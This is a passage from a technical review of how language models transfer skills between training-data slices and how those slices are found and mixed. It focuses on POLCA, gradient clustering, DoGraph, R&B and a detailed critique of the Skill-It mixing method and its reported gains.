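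*ShapleyLaw* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that averages a member's contribution across all the groups it could join. Its formula combines the contributions of the languages in a mixture into one number for each target language. For English, French, German and Korean, the predicted losses were close to the actual losses on mixtures not used in the fitting. The largest model had 1.46 billion parameters.

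Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, measured transfer among seven programming languages with 28 runs, one for each language and one for each of the 21 pairs. Every run used 128 billion tokens. The single-language runs went through the same 64 billion tokens twice, and the joint runs replaced the second pass with 64 billion tokens of another language. A positive link therefore means that new text in language i helps language j more than repeating the text in j does. This is easier to achieve than helping more than new text in j would.

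Six of the seven programming languages did better when paired with any other language than when repeated. Java's loss, for example, was 0.718 when paired with C# and 0.903 when repeated. The exception was Python, which did slightly worse with five of its six partners, although adding it lowered the loss on Java by 0.054 and on JavaScript by 0.030. The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with caution, because Yang and colleagues' printed formula has the opposite sign to their description of it, and some figures in their table don't match their text.

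### Components and whole tasks under reinforcement learning

All these measurements use loss on text. In reinforcement learning, a model instead attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between single operations and tasks composed of several. A single operation might be inserting a value at a given position in a list. A composed task might be inserting one value, deleting another, inserting a third, and then giving the final list. They trained one copy of a model only on single operations and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of steps, and rewarded only correct final answers.

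Training on composed tasks improved accuracy on both composed tasks and single operations, while training on single operations often improved accuracy on those operations but didn't reliably improve it on composed tasks. The pattern held for models from three families. It was strongest for a task in which the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. On that task, the model trained on single operations got nearly all of them right, but its accuracy on composed problems quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew longer.

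In effect, this is the single-slice rule with accuracy in place of loss. The stronger link runs from the whole task to its parts, whereas a chart of prerequisites would run from the parts to the whole. This may be partly because a composed problem contains several operations, so the same number of training steps gives the model more practice on each.

He and colleagues give two reasons why training on the parts of a task transfers weakly to the whole. First, errors accumulate. A model that makes mistakes on 2% of steps could fail on as many as 40% of 20-step problems. Second, composed tasks put the model in situations that single-operation training rarely covers. The second reason probably explains more of the lack of improvement. If steps were independent, raising the accuracy per step from 95% to 97% would raise success on 20-step problems from 36% to 54%, so practice on the parts would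 help more if accumulation were the only problem. But when problems mixed insertions and deletions, a model trained on single operations stayed close to its original accuracy as the number of switches between the two increased. It seems to have learned the operations without learning to carry the result of one into another.

They found the same asymmetry in a small pilot on tool use, where the model had to turn a user's request into either one function call or several.

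### From small models to large ones

Measuring links on a small proxy model saves money only if a larger model has similar links. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly by measuring a graph for Natural Instructions on the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and using it to choose training data for the 1.3-billion-parameter version. The larger model's average loss over 23 categories was 1.883, compared with 1.907 for stratified sampling and 1.985 for random sampling.

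The improvement over random sampling is clear, but most of it came from sampling the categories equally (stratified sampling). Using the graph lowered the average loss by a further 0.024, which is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.03 on each average. The graph gave a lower loss than stratified sampling on only 12 of the 23 categories. Most of the further gain came from one category, detecting punctuation errors, where the loss was 2.726 with the graph and 3.188 with stratified sampling. Without that category, the average gain shrinks to about 0.003. On LEGO, a graph from the small model also gave the larger model a lower average loss than random or stratified sampling did. The difference was clearest on skill 5, the hardest.

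These results show that a graph measured on a small model can be usable for a model ten times larger, but they are weak evidence that the links between skills stayed the same. A direct test would be to measure the graph again on the larger model and compare the two. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the drawbacks of using smaller models and shorter runs still needed thorough investigation.

Other measurements suggest that only part of the pattern will carry over to larger models. Transfer patterns were similar across sizes of T5, which is encouraging. But Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages to the training data harms each language less in larger models, which have more capacity to share. A small proxy would therefore tend to exaggerate interference, and could show a negative link where a large model has none.

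Learning rate and batch size, as well as model size, can change which skills are best trained together. Fifty and colleagues trained models on all 511 possible combinations of their nine face attributes to find the best groups, then repeated this with double the learning rate. At the normal rate, the groups that were best at the doubled rate gave test accuracy 1.2% to 3.2% lower than the best groups for the normal rate. Halving the batch size, the number of examples in each step, also changed which groups were best. Developers often change both learning rate and batch size when they move from a proxy to a full-sized model.

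### Links without training runs

Measurement becomes impractical when the list of skills is long. *CurLL* divides a school curriculum into 1,343 specific abilities. Testing them in pairs would take 902,496 training runs, and even the single-slice procedure would take 1,343. The researchers instead got their prerequisite labels from a language model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

*CurLL* checked the labels by counting edges between the five stages of the curriculum. As expected, far more edges ran from earlier stages to later ones than the reverse, and the paper attributes the backward edges to mistakes by the labelling model. This check can only catch mistakes that point backwards. If the model wrongly labelled a stage 1 ability as a prerequisite for a stage 3 one, the edge would look correct. *CurLL* also includes training runs, but they use the data for whole stages, so those runs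 can't confirm or refute a link between two abilities.

Labels, like any graph drawn from intuition, can also miss unexpected links. Kim and colleagues found, for instance, that training on questions about social situations improved a model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a link that a labelling model might well have missed. Labels could still narrow down which pairs to measure, at the risk of leaving out such links.

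Kim and colleagues also combined the two kinds of evidence. When task A clearly helped B and B clearly helped C, A usually helped C as well. The share of cases where this held rose from 88% to 97% as they required stronger links. They used this pattern to rank the most helpful sources for a new task with only 32 examples and no training runs. For each task B they had already studied, they averaged the measured transfer from A to B with an estimate of how much B would help the new task, based on text similarity. Adding these indirect estimates to a direct comparison of the text raised the ranking score from 64.5 to 71.5, where 100 is a perfect ranking.

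## Finding the slices from training signals

All the measurements so far used slices that a person had chosen by source, task category, language or digit. Such labels can produce a complete or empty graph, and the most useful grouping may be one that nobody thought of. Training signals can help identify better slices, because examples that need the same skill should become easier at the same points in training and have similar gradients.

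### Recovering five known skills

Chen and colleagues tried the first clue on LEGO, where they knew which skill each example belonged to. They took 500 held-out examples, 100 for each of the five skills, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into five groups without using the skill labels.

They compared two ways of describing an example, by its embedding and by its record of losses. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. To get the losses, they trained ten models for 6,000 steps each and computed the loss on every example at 120 checkpoints per run, which gave 1,200 losses per example.

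| Description of each example | Examples sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Embedding from Sentence-BERT, a separate text model | 23.9% |
| Starting model's embedding of the last token | 24.8% |
| Starting model's embedding, averaged over tokens | 25.2% |
| Embedding of the last token after training on LEGO | 38.4% |
| Losses from ten runs | 61.0% |

Random sorting would score about 20%, or slightly more if each group gets its most favourable label, so three of the four embeddings did little better than chance. LEGO examples all look alike. Skill 2 differs from skill 4 only in the number of reasoning steps the question needs, and the wording barely reflects that number.

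Grouping examples by their losses worked much better, but it still put 39% of them in the wrong group. The test was also easier than a real one would be, because Chen and colleagues knew how many groups to look for and gave each run a different random mixture of the five skills. A run with many examples of skill 4 would tend to teach that skill early, which helps to separate its examples from the others. Varying the mixture this way requires already knowing which examples belong to which skill.

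### Splitting the loss by direction

A single loss curve can hide skills. If an example needs several skills, its loss may fall in stages that match no single group. If a model learns two skills at the same time, their examples may end up in one group.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tackles both problems with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). The method assumes that a model gains different skills by moving in different directions through its parameter space. It has four steps.

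1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions already chosen. This is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, once the earlier directions have been removed. Discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, since movement there is probably oscillation.
2. For each example, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction.
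3. Add up these changes to get a curve for each example and direction. For each direction, drop the examples whose loss rises and cluster the remaining curves.
4. Look for a breakthrough in each cluster, meaning a sudden fall in the curves.

For an example x and a direction b of length one, the change in step 2 is roughly

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

where θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the parameters at two successive checkpoints. The first factor is how steeply the loss on x rises along b, and the second is how far the model moved along b. POLCA also adds a correction for curvature, which made little difference in practice.

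Suppose the model moves 0.1 along one direction, where the slope of the loss is −3, and 0.2 along another, where the slope is 1.4. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.30 and the second raises it by 0.28. The total loss falls by only 0.02, so its curve looks flat even though the model has made a large gain along the first direction.

Clustering each direction separately allows one example to belong to several groups. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, also leaves out examples that fit no group.

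To date a breakthrough on a curve f, Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

They describe this as the start of the breakthrough, but the expression as printed is largest at the end of the drop, where a falling curve levels off. They call a breakthrough hidden if its average time within a cluster comes after the overall loss has flattened.

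They first tested POLCA on three-digit addition, using a model with 9 million parameters that had to produce the whole sum. They tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 held-out sums. Some of these digits need two skills. To get the tens digit of 606 + 879, for example, the model must add 0 and 7 and carry the 1 from the ones column.

Clustering the plain losses separated the digit positions fairly well but missed carrying. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry, about the share expected by chance. In the best POLCA cluster, 97% did, and that cluster contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm kept. The strongest direction picked out the thousands digit, and the next picked out carrying across all columns. POLCA therefore found divisions by both digit position and operation in the same training run.

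The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because its 97% is the best result from up to 50 directions, while the plain losses gave only one clustering. But POLCA's next two best clusters were also mostly carries, at 95% and 90%.

The choice of directions mattered less for finding carries than the method's design suggests. Even with random directions, the best cluster had 90% carries, so most of the improvement came from splitting the loss at all. But high-curvature directions were much better at revealing late changes. With them, 35.5% of clusters had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 3.1% for random directions and none for plain losses.

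For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and clustered 12,600 tokens. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The loss on similar-looking phrases that did not rename anything, such as items in a list, tended to move the opposite way along the same direction. Plain losses revealed only one simple skill, finishing nouns that span several tokens.

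The English result is harder to judge because there is no list of correct skills. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. A cluster got a label if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of it at a single position, either the predicted token or one of the three tokens before it. The researchers then refined the labels by hand. This shows that many clusters are easy to describe, which is weaker evidence than recovering a skill known in advance.

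### Clustering predictions by gradient

The second clue, similar gradients, requires only one trained model and no record of its training. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to look for quanta, their term for indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model has either learned or not. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanisms for two predictions, the gradients of the two losses should point in similar directions.

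"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers, predicted with more than 90% confidence. It excluded tokens the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text. It then computed a gradient for each remaining token, scaled the gradients to the same length, and used the angles between them to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

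Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. A few captured a more general rule, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence, so the predicted tokens were different numbers.

This method puts each token in exactly one cluster, which is right only if each prediction depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues call that assumption "likely unrealistic", and their own data are evidence against it. They tracked the loss on individual tokens across models of increasing size. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, as it would if models of that size had gained a single relevant skill. More often it fell at several sizes, which suggests that the prediction draws on several skills. They chose confident predictions partly because they thought these were more likely to depend on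 one skill.

Gradient clustering can get the sizes of the groups wrong even when every example needs exactly one skill. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string add up to an odd number. A subtask ten times further down the frequency ranking was about 25 times rarer. Examples of the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average, but a cluster ten times further down the size ranking was only about 13 times smaller. Someone who used such clusters to estimate how common each skill is in a dataset could be badly wrong.

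### Regrouping the training data

POLCA and the method from Michaud and colleagues cluster single tokens, but developers usually choose whole documents. A page about tax law might contain an arithmetic carry, a list and a phrase that renames a noun, so a token cluster can't serve directly as a slice in an ordinary mixture. Methods for regrouping training data therefore cluster longer pieces of text.

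*Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (Xu, Sun et al., 2026) argues that the groups should reflect how the model responds to the data. Its method, DoGraph, computes a gradient for each training example and compresses it to 5,000 numbers by random projection. It then sorts the examples into 11 groups and weights each group. It repeats this during training because the groups change. Early on, gradients from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers formed separate clusters, but later they largely overlapped.

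A 300-million-parameter model trained with DoGraph on SlimPajama, a collection of text from seven sources, reached an average accuracy of 37.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.4% when every example had equal weight. But weighting examples by their individual losses, without groups, reached 37.2%, with almost the same perplexity (3.10, against 3.09 for DoGraph). With a 3-billion-parameter model and a different dataset, DoGraph had a larger advantage over this method, 43.1% to 41.7%.

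DoGraph clearly improved training, but these results don't show that the new groups caused the improvement, because DoGraph also changed how the examples were weighted. Applying the same weighting rule to the original sources would separate the two effects.

*DIDS* (2025) also groups data by gradient. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 61.4 with 18 source-based groups to 62.0 with 36 gradient-based groups, 62.3 with 72 and about 62.7 with 1,152. Both the grouping method and the number of groups changed, so some of the gain may come from finer control over the mixture. A fairer comparison would use 18 gradient-based groups.

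Other work regroups data by meaning, which takes less computation. Topic Over Source, a method from Chen, Miao and colleagues, uses embeddings and a language model to sort text into topics. With the same mixing method and training budget, grouping by topic gave better results than grouping by source. *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) also clusters documents by embedding, then removes low-quality clusters and merges similar ones.

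In *R&B*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest test of regrouping, because they changed the groups but kept the sampling rule the same. They argue that examples in a group should have similar gradients, but they form the groups from text embeddings and use gradients only to set the proportions. They regrouped Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions, from eight task types such as summarisation and brainstorming into seven clusters, several of them organised by subject, such as music or sport.

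The table shows the final loss of a 125-million-parameter model with the original and the new groups. Skill-It is Chen and colleagues' method for using a skills graph to choose data.

| Dataset | Number of groups | Loss with equal sampling | Loss with Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 38 → 30 | 2.591 → 2.454 | 2.632 → 2.812 |
| Natural Instructions, separate test tasks | 60 → 100 | 2.877 → 2.871 | 2.911 → 2.881 |
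| Dolly | 8 → 7 | 2.788 → 2.761 | 2.786 → 2.778 |

Regrouping improved the results of equal sampling on all three datasets, although the gain was tiny on the second. Part of the gain may come from a change in proportions, because sampling 30 new clusters equally gives the model a different mix of examples than sampling 38 task types equally, even if neither grouping is better.

It is also surprising that embeddings helped at all, given how badly they did on LEGO. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) found little correlation between the similarity of two instructions' meanings and the similarity of their gradients. It clustered instruction data by gradient and trained a separate set of add-on weights for each cluster, which beat an earlier gradient-clustering method by 4.2% on average. This supports using gradients to decide which examples to train on separately, but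 a developer who wants a single model needs groups that work well in a mixture.

Embeddings may do better on natural text than on LEGO because subject and skill are often correlated in natural text, while every LEGO example has the same subject.

### Settings, cost and random seeds

These methods don't determine how many skills there are. DoGraph worked best with 11 groups and got worse with more, while scores for *DIDS* levelled off but didn't fall, even with 1,152 groups. Ge and colleagues found that the best number varied widely between datasets. On three of four datasets, the final loss correlated moderately to strongly with a measure of how compact and well separated the clusters were. A developer might therefore be able to choose the number without training a model for each option, but would still be choosing it for one dataset and one purpose.

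POLCA needs a minimum cluster size, though not the number of clusters in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned the clustering settings on addition, where they could check the result, and used similar relative values for English. The minimum was 150 of 5,000 tokens for addition and 300 of 12,600 for English, so a skill that appears in less than about 2% of the English tokens could not form its own cluster. Spanish question generation would be too rare in Natural Instructions unless the researcher sampled more of it, so the method could miss the skills that most need help from other data.

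Another obstacle is the compute and storage these methods need. The LEGO test used ten training runs. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations, which Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible for larger models. Michaud and colleagues' comparison of 10,000 tokens took a few hours on one GPU, even for a very small model. Storing the gradients for all those tokens at four bytes per number would take about 760 gigabytes, and this grows with model size and the number of tokens.

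Compressed gradients and small proxy models make regrouping much more practical. DoGraph took 4.5% longer than a method based on fixed sources. *DIDS* had an average score of 62.3 when a 500-million-parameter proxy grouped the data and 62.5 when the 8-billion-parameter target model did. That is encouraging, although the two models may have grouped the data differently. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) conclude from a wider survey, *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, that evidence for transfer between model sizes and comparisons of total cost are both still limited.

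The slices might also depend on the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not compare clusters from runs with different seeds. Chen and colleagues used ten runs but pooled all the losses before clustering, so their result doesn't show whether clustering each run separately would have given the same groups. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp drop in loss on one token could be noise, and that training several seeds per model size would give a better test.

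To check this, a researcher could train two models that differ only in their seeds, cluster the same examples with each, and count how often two examples grouped together by one model are also grouped together by the other. If agreement were low, the clusters would be specific to one training run, and the researcher could not rely on them to plan the next.

### Learning together and helping each other

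Even perfectly stable clusters would not supply the edges of a skills graph. The losses on two groups of examples may fall at the same time just because the groups are equally hard or equally frequent. In the artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, how long the network took to learn a subtask depended strongly on how common it was, so subtasks with similar frequencies tended to improve at similar times, even though learning which three bits matter for one gives no obvious help with another.

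Groups can also help each other without improving together, so looking only for skills that are learned together would miss some links. In addition problems, the digit positions have clearly different loss curves, which is why plain losses could separate them. But training on the tens digit still helped a model learn the ones digit faster.

Gradient similarity comes closer to measuring whether training on one example helps with another, but it describes help within a cluster, while a skills graph needs links between clusters. If clustering put every pair of mutually helpful examples in the same cluster, the graph might have almost no links. The most distinct slices are therefore not necessarily the best ones for a skills graph.

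Researchers have to train models to measure whether the new slices help each other. Ge and colleagues did this when they ran Skill-It on their clusters. On Natural Instructions, Skill-It reached a loss of 2.812, much worse than the 2.454 from sampling the same clusters equally. On Dolly it was slightly worse, at 2.778 against 2.761. It was also slightly worse on the separate test tasks, but it had only half as many training steps. Regrouping had improved equal sampling in every case, but using the measured links between the new groups gave no further benefit. These clusters came from text embeddings, so slices found from losses or gradients might do better, but they would need the same test.

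## Choosing training data with a skills graph

Skill-It, which did worse than equal sampling on those clusters, turns a transfer matrix into a training mixture. Chen and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that samples the relevant slices equally. The difference between their results is a rough estimate of how much using the measured links helps beyond balancing the mixture.

### Skill-stratified sampling

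The simpler method, skill-stratified sampling, drops every slice that doesn't help with the skills a developer wants and samples equally from the rest. If the goal is to learn every skill in the training data, all the slices are relevant, so this is ordinary stratified sampling. If the goal is to learn one target skill, the method samples equally from the target's own slice and every slice with a positive entry in the target's column of A. If the target skills have no training data, it samples equally from every slice that helps with at least one of them.

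This method uses only the sign of a link, so a slice that barely helps gets as much weight as one that helps a lot. The shares also never change, so a fifth of the training examples would go to the first LEGO skill until the end of the run, even though a model learns it very early.

### How Skill-It sets the mixture

Skill-It divides training into T rounds and can choose a new mixture for each one. The aim is to minimise the average loss across the target skills after the last round. Trying out every sequence of mixtures would take far too many training runs, so Chen and colleagues assume a formula for how one round changes the losses. The simplest candidate says that the loss on skill j falls by a fraction proportional to slice j's share of the mixture, but this ignores help from other slices. They therefore use

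Lⱼ(t+1) = Lⱼ(t) × (1 − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼpᵢ)

where Lⱼ(t) is the loss on skill j at the start of round t and pᵢ is the share of slice i. For example, suppose slice 1 has an entry of 0.1 for skill 2, and slice 2 has an entry of 0.2 for its own skill. A round split evenly between these two slices would remove 15% of the loss on skill 2.

Under this formula, a constant mixture removes the same fraction of the remaining loss in every round, so the loss approaches zero. That is reasonable for LEGO, where each question has one right answer, but less realistic for natural text, because even a perfect model can't know which of several suitable words a writer chose. The formula will therefore overestimate how much the loss can still fall on slices where it is high because the text is unpredictable.

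Choosing all the mixtures together is difficult even with the formula. Skill-It chooses greedily, considering only the average loss after the next round. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested this shortcut in *Aioli* and found that greedy choices gave the best sequence of mixtures on two of three datasets.

According to the formula, the next round reduces the total loss by Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ, where

gᵢ = Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ

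The number gᵢ is the value of training on slice i. It is high if the slice helps a lot with skills that still have a high loss. The greedy solution would be to spend the whole round on the slice with the highest gᵢ, which is risky when the formula is only approximate. Skill-It therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the current mixture q. The penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. The new mixture minimises

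−η Σᵢ pᵢgᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where a larger η allows bigger changes. Setting the derivative for each share to zero, while requiring the shares to sum to one, gives ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = ηgᵢ + c, with the same constant c for every slice. The update is therefore

pᵢ ∝ qᵢ exp(η Σⱼ AᵢⱼLⱼ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand sides must still be divided by their sum. This update method, which penalizes the distance moved at each step, is called mirror descent.

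### One step worked through

In an example with three slices, the mixture starts out uniform and η is 0.5. Each slice helps its own skill with strength 1. Slice 1 also helps skill 2, and slice 2 also helps skill 3, both with strength 0.5. The rows of A are then (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1).

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss on its own skill | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
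| Value gᵢ | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| exp(0.5 × gᵢ) | 1.22 | 1.61 | 1.42 |
| New share with the graph | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| New share without the graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The value of slice 2 is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.95. Without the graph, each slice counts only for its own skill, so gᵢ is the loss, and slice 3 gets the largest share. With the graph, slice 2 gets the largest share because it helps with two skills that the model hasn't learned yet. After one step, the graph changes the shares of slices 2 and 3 by only three or four percentage points.

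### The moving window

When the update runs many times, the exponents add up, so the mixture depends on every loss since the start of training. Each new round then has less and less influence. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues add up only the losses from the last w rounds:

pᵢ ∝ exp(η × the sum of gᵢ over the last w rounds)

Every experiment with more than one round used w = 3. The first round has no earlier losses to use, so the mixture depends only on the row sums of A, as if every loss were 1.

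The window also affects the mixture at the end of training. Once the losses reach zero, the mixture stops changing under the original update but drifts back to equal shares with the window. That makes little difference to a developer who wants every skill, but it is odd for one who wants a single skill, because the helper slices end up with as much weight as the target. Chen and colleagues noticed this and tried weakening the links and the penalty over time, but preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

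If every slice helps every skill equally, including its own, all the values gᵢ are the same and Skill-It becomes stratified sampling. If no slice helps another, the weights depend only on each slice's own loss. Chen and colleagues describe this as sampling in proportion to the loss, but their formula uses the exponential of the loss, which gives different shares.

Skill-It is designed to lower the average loss across skills. When the goal was instead to bring every skill up to a set level, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* that Skill-It needed 7.8% more tokens than equal sampling.

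### Results when the goal is many skills

The table compares three ways of sampling training data for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Random sampling draws examples from the dataset without correcting any imbalance in it.

| Experiment | Random | Skill-stratified | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, five skills (accuracy) | 62.9% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Natural Instructions, 23 task categories (loss) | 2.173 | 2.115 | 2.103 |
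| Natural Instructions, 12 unseen categories (loss) | 2.546 | 2.572 | 2.540 |

On LEGO, Skill-It beat random sampling by 36.5 percentage points, and sampling the skills equally accounts for 35.6 of them. The remaining 0.9 points amount to four or five of the 500 validation questions.

The random baseline did so badly because Chen and colleagues had made the dataset uneven, with the five skills in the ratio 1:1:1:3:5. The model trained on it got every skill 1 question right but was close to guessing on the other four skills. Skill 5 made up 45% of its data, yet its accuracy on that skill was 54.4%. With equal sampling, skill 5 made up 20% of the data and accuracy reached 98.2%. This is good evidence that the skills are linked, since the model learned skill 5 much better from fewer skill 5 examples when it also saw more examples of the easier skills. But a developer could get this benefit by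 sampling the skills equally, without measuring any links between them.

Skill-It's clearer advantage on LEGO was that it learned faster. In the final published version, its average accuracy halfway through training was at least 8.3 points higher than any other method's. Skill-It gave extra weight to skill 2 at first, and skill 1's weight fell below 10% by step 1,000. The weight on skills 3, 4 and 5 rose until about step 3,000, and the weights on all the skills became roughly equal as their losses approached zero.

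In the published version, repeated LEGO runs gave almost the same final accuracies for these three methods (62.1%, 98.5% and 99.3%), but much higher accuracies for two other baselines. Ranking individual examples from easy to hard gave 85.4%, up from 63.6% in the preprint, and ranking them from hard to easy gave 89.6%, up from 61.3%. The benefit of balance therefore looks reliable, but Skill-It's lead over methods that rank examples is much less certain.

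Three-digit addition helps test whether balance explains most of the LEGO gain, because its "imbalanced" dataset was already nearly balanced, with the digit positions in the ratio 13:14:18. If balance does explain it, equal sampling should make little difference here. In the preprint, the final losses were 0.011 for random sampling, 0.012 for equal sampling and 0.009 for Skill-It, and these differences were well within the reported uncertainty. Skill-It did learn faster. In the published version, its accuracy halfway through training was at least 8.7 points above every other method's, although most methods eventually reached 100%.

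### Natural Instructions

For the 23 task categories, Skill-It lowered the average loss by 0.070 compared with random sampling. Equal sampling alone lowered it by 0.058. The remaining 0.012 is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.03 on each average.

Equal sampling also has an advantage in this comparison because the score counts every category equally. Weighting categories by their share of the dataset would favour random sampling more. Random sampling did better on question answering, for example, with a loss of 2.277 compared with 2.542 for equal sampling.

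This experiment used a single round (T = 1), so Skill-It set fixed proportions from the graph before training and never updated them in response to the losses. The result therefore provides some evidence about the measured links, but none about adapting the mixture to what the model has learned.

Skill-It had a lower loss than equal sampling in 13 of the 23 categories and a higher loss in the other 10. In 15 of the 23, its loss fell between those of random and equal sampling, as one would expect if the graph's mixture were a compromise between natural and equal proportions. If so, a simple blend of the two might do as well without a graph. Chen and colleagues did not test such a blend, which would be a stronger baseline than either random or equal sampling.

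On the 12 unseen categories, however, skill-stratified sampling did worse than random sampling, with a loss of 2.572 compared with 2.546. Balancing the training slices has no obvious advantage when the evaluation is on other tasks, and it can take weight away from large categories that help. Skill-It had the lowest loss on 11 of the 12, so the links seem to have been useful, but its average loss was only 0.006 lower than that of random sampling, or about 0.2%.

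Even this small gain depended on the setting of η. Skill-It beat both other methods on 11 categories when η was 0.2, the value used for the reported result. It beat them on 9 categories at 0.1, 5 at 0.5, and only 3 at 0.8. A developer who picked the wrong value would have lost the benefit, and checking several values takes more training runs.

### Results when the goal is one skill

Chen and colleagues also used Skill-It to teach a model a single target skill. The table compares its results with those of the equal mixtures from their earlier demonstrations, which are the same mixtures that skill-stratified sampling produces. All figures are relative to training on the target skill alone.

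| Target skill | Measure | Equal mixture | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO skill 3 | Steps to a loss of 0.01 | 35.9% fewer | 38.1% fewer |
| Ones digit in addition | Steps to a loss of 0.01 | 32% fewer | 59% fewer |
| Spanish question generation | Loss after 600 steps | 4.1% lower | 5.3% lower |
| Stance detection | Loss after 600 steps | 11% lower | 13.6% lower |

For three of the four targets, most of the gain came from adding related data in equal parts. The exception was the ones digit, where Skill-It's changing weights nearly doubled the gain.

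These gains are better evidence for the skills graph than the results on many skills, because here even the equal mixture depends on knowing which slices help. Every method also had the same training budget in the main run, so the comparison is fair on compute for that stage. Still, there were few slices to choose from, because the researchers had already picked out those that could plausibly help, three for Spanish question generation and only one for stance detection. Using the graph to find the useful slices among all 59 categories would have been a much harder test.

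### The RedPajama result

The largest experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 1 trillion tokens. Chen and colleagues trained it on up to 3 billion more tokens from RedPajama's seven sources. The target skills were eight benchmark tasks, including science questions and sentence completion. Skill-It again used one round, so its mixture was fixed: 42% C4, 19% GitHub, 14% ArXiv, 9% StackExchange, 7% CommonCrawl, 5% Wikipedia and 4% books. The baseline gave each source an equal share, about 14%.

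According to the abstract, Skill-It achieved higher accuracy with 1 billion tokens than uniform sampling did with 3 billion. The two accuracies are almost identical, however, so the result may not show a threefold saving in data.

| Additional tokens | Uniform sampling | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| 2 billion | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 3 billion | 64.3% | 64.4% |

The claim rests on eight-task averages of 64.4% for Skill-It and 64.3% for uniform sampling, a gap of 0.14 points before rounding. Nearly all of that gap comes from one task, COPA, where Skill-It scored 82% and uniform sampling scored 81%. That one-point difference raises Skill-It's average by 0.125 points.

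The comparison between 1 billion and 3 billion tokens is also misleading because extra training made so little difference. Uniform sampling gained only about 0.1 points from its last 2 billion tokens and Skill-It gained nothing, so a small difference in accuracy looks like a large difference in data. After 3 billion tokens, Skill-It was ahead of uniform sampling on three tasks, behind on four and level on one.

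This experiment gives almost no evidence about whether a skills graph helps at this scale. The data mixture can matter much more when a model is trained from scratch than when it has already trained on a trillion tokens. Mayee Chen, who led the work on Skill-It, later took a different approach for pre-training Olmo 3. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained many small proxy models on different fixed mixtures and fitted a regression to predict which mixture would work best.

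### Removing the graph or the updates

Skill-It differs from equal sampling because it uses measured links between skills and adjusts the mixture to the current losses. To test these differences separately, Chen and colleagues ran one version without a graph, in which each slice counts only for its own skill, and one without updates, in which the first mixture stays fixed. They tried each version with four values of η.

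On LEGO, full Skill-It reached a lower loss on every skill than the version without the graph or the version without updates. Without the graph, the method gave a lot of weight to the hard skills early on, because their losses were high, before the model had learned the easier skills that help with them. Without updates, it kept giving weight to the easier skills after the model had mastered them.

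On addition, neither the graph nor the updates made much difference on average. Skill-It did better than the version without a graph on the tens digit, and better than the version without updates on the ones digit. The differences were also small in the single-skill LEGO experiment, where Skill-It reached a loss of 0.05 in 2,000 steps and the version without a graph took 2,050 to 2,200. For Spanish question generation and stance detection, Skill-It reached a lower loss than either version.

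Updates are most useful when the model finishes learning some skills long before others, as on LEGO. In natural text, the losses tend to fall together and none gets close to zero, so updates help less. On the unseen categories in Natural Instructions, for example, the average loss was between 2.541 and 2.551 without updates, depending on η, compared with 2.540 for full Skill-It.

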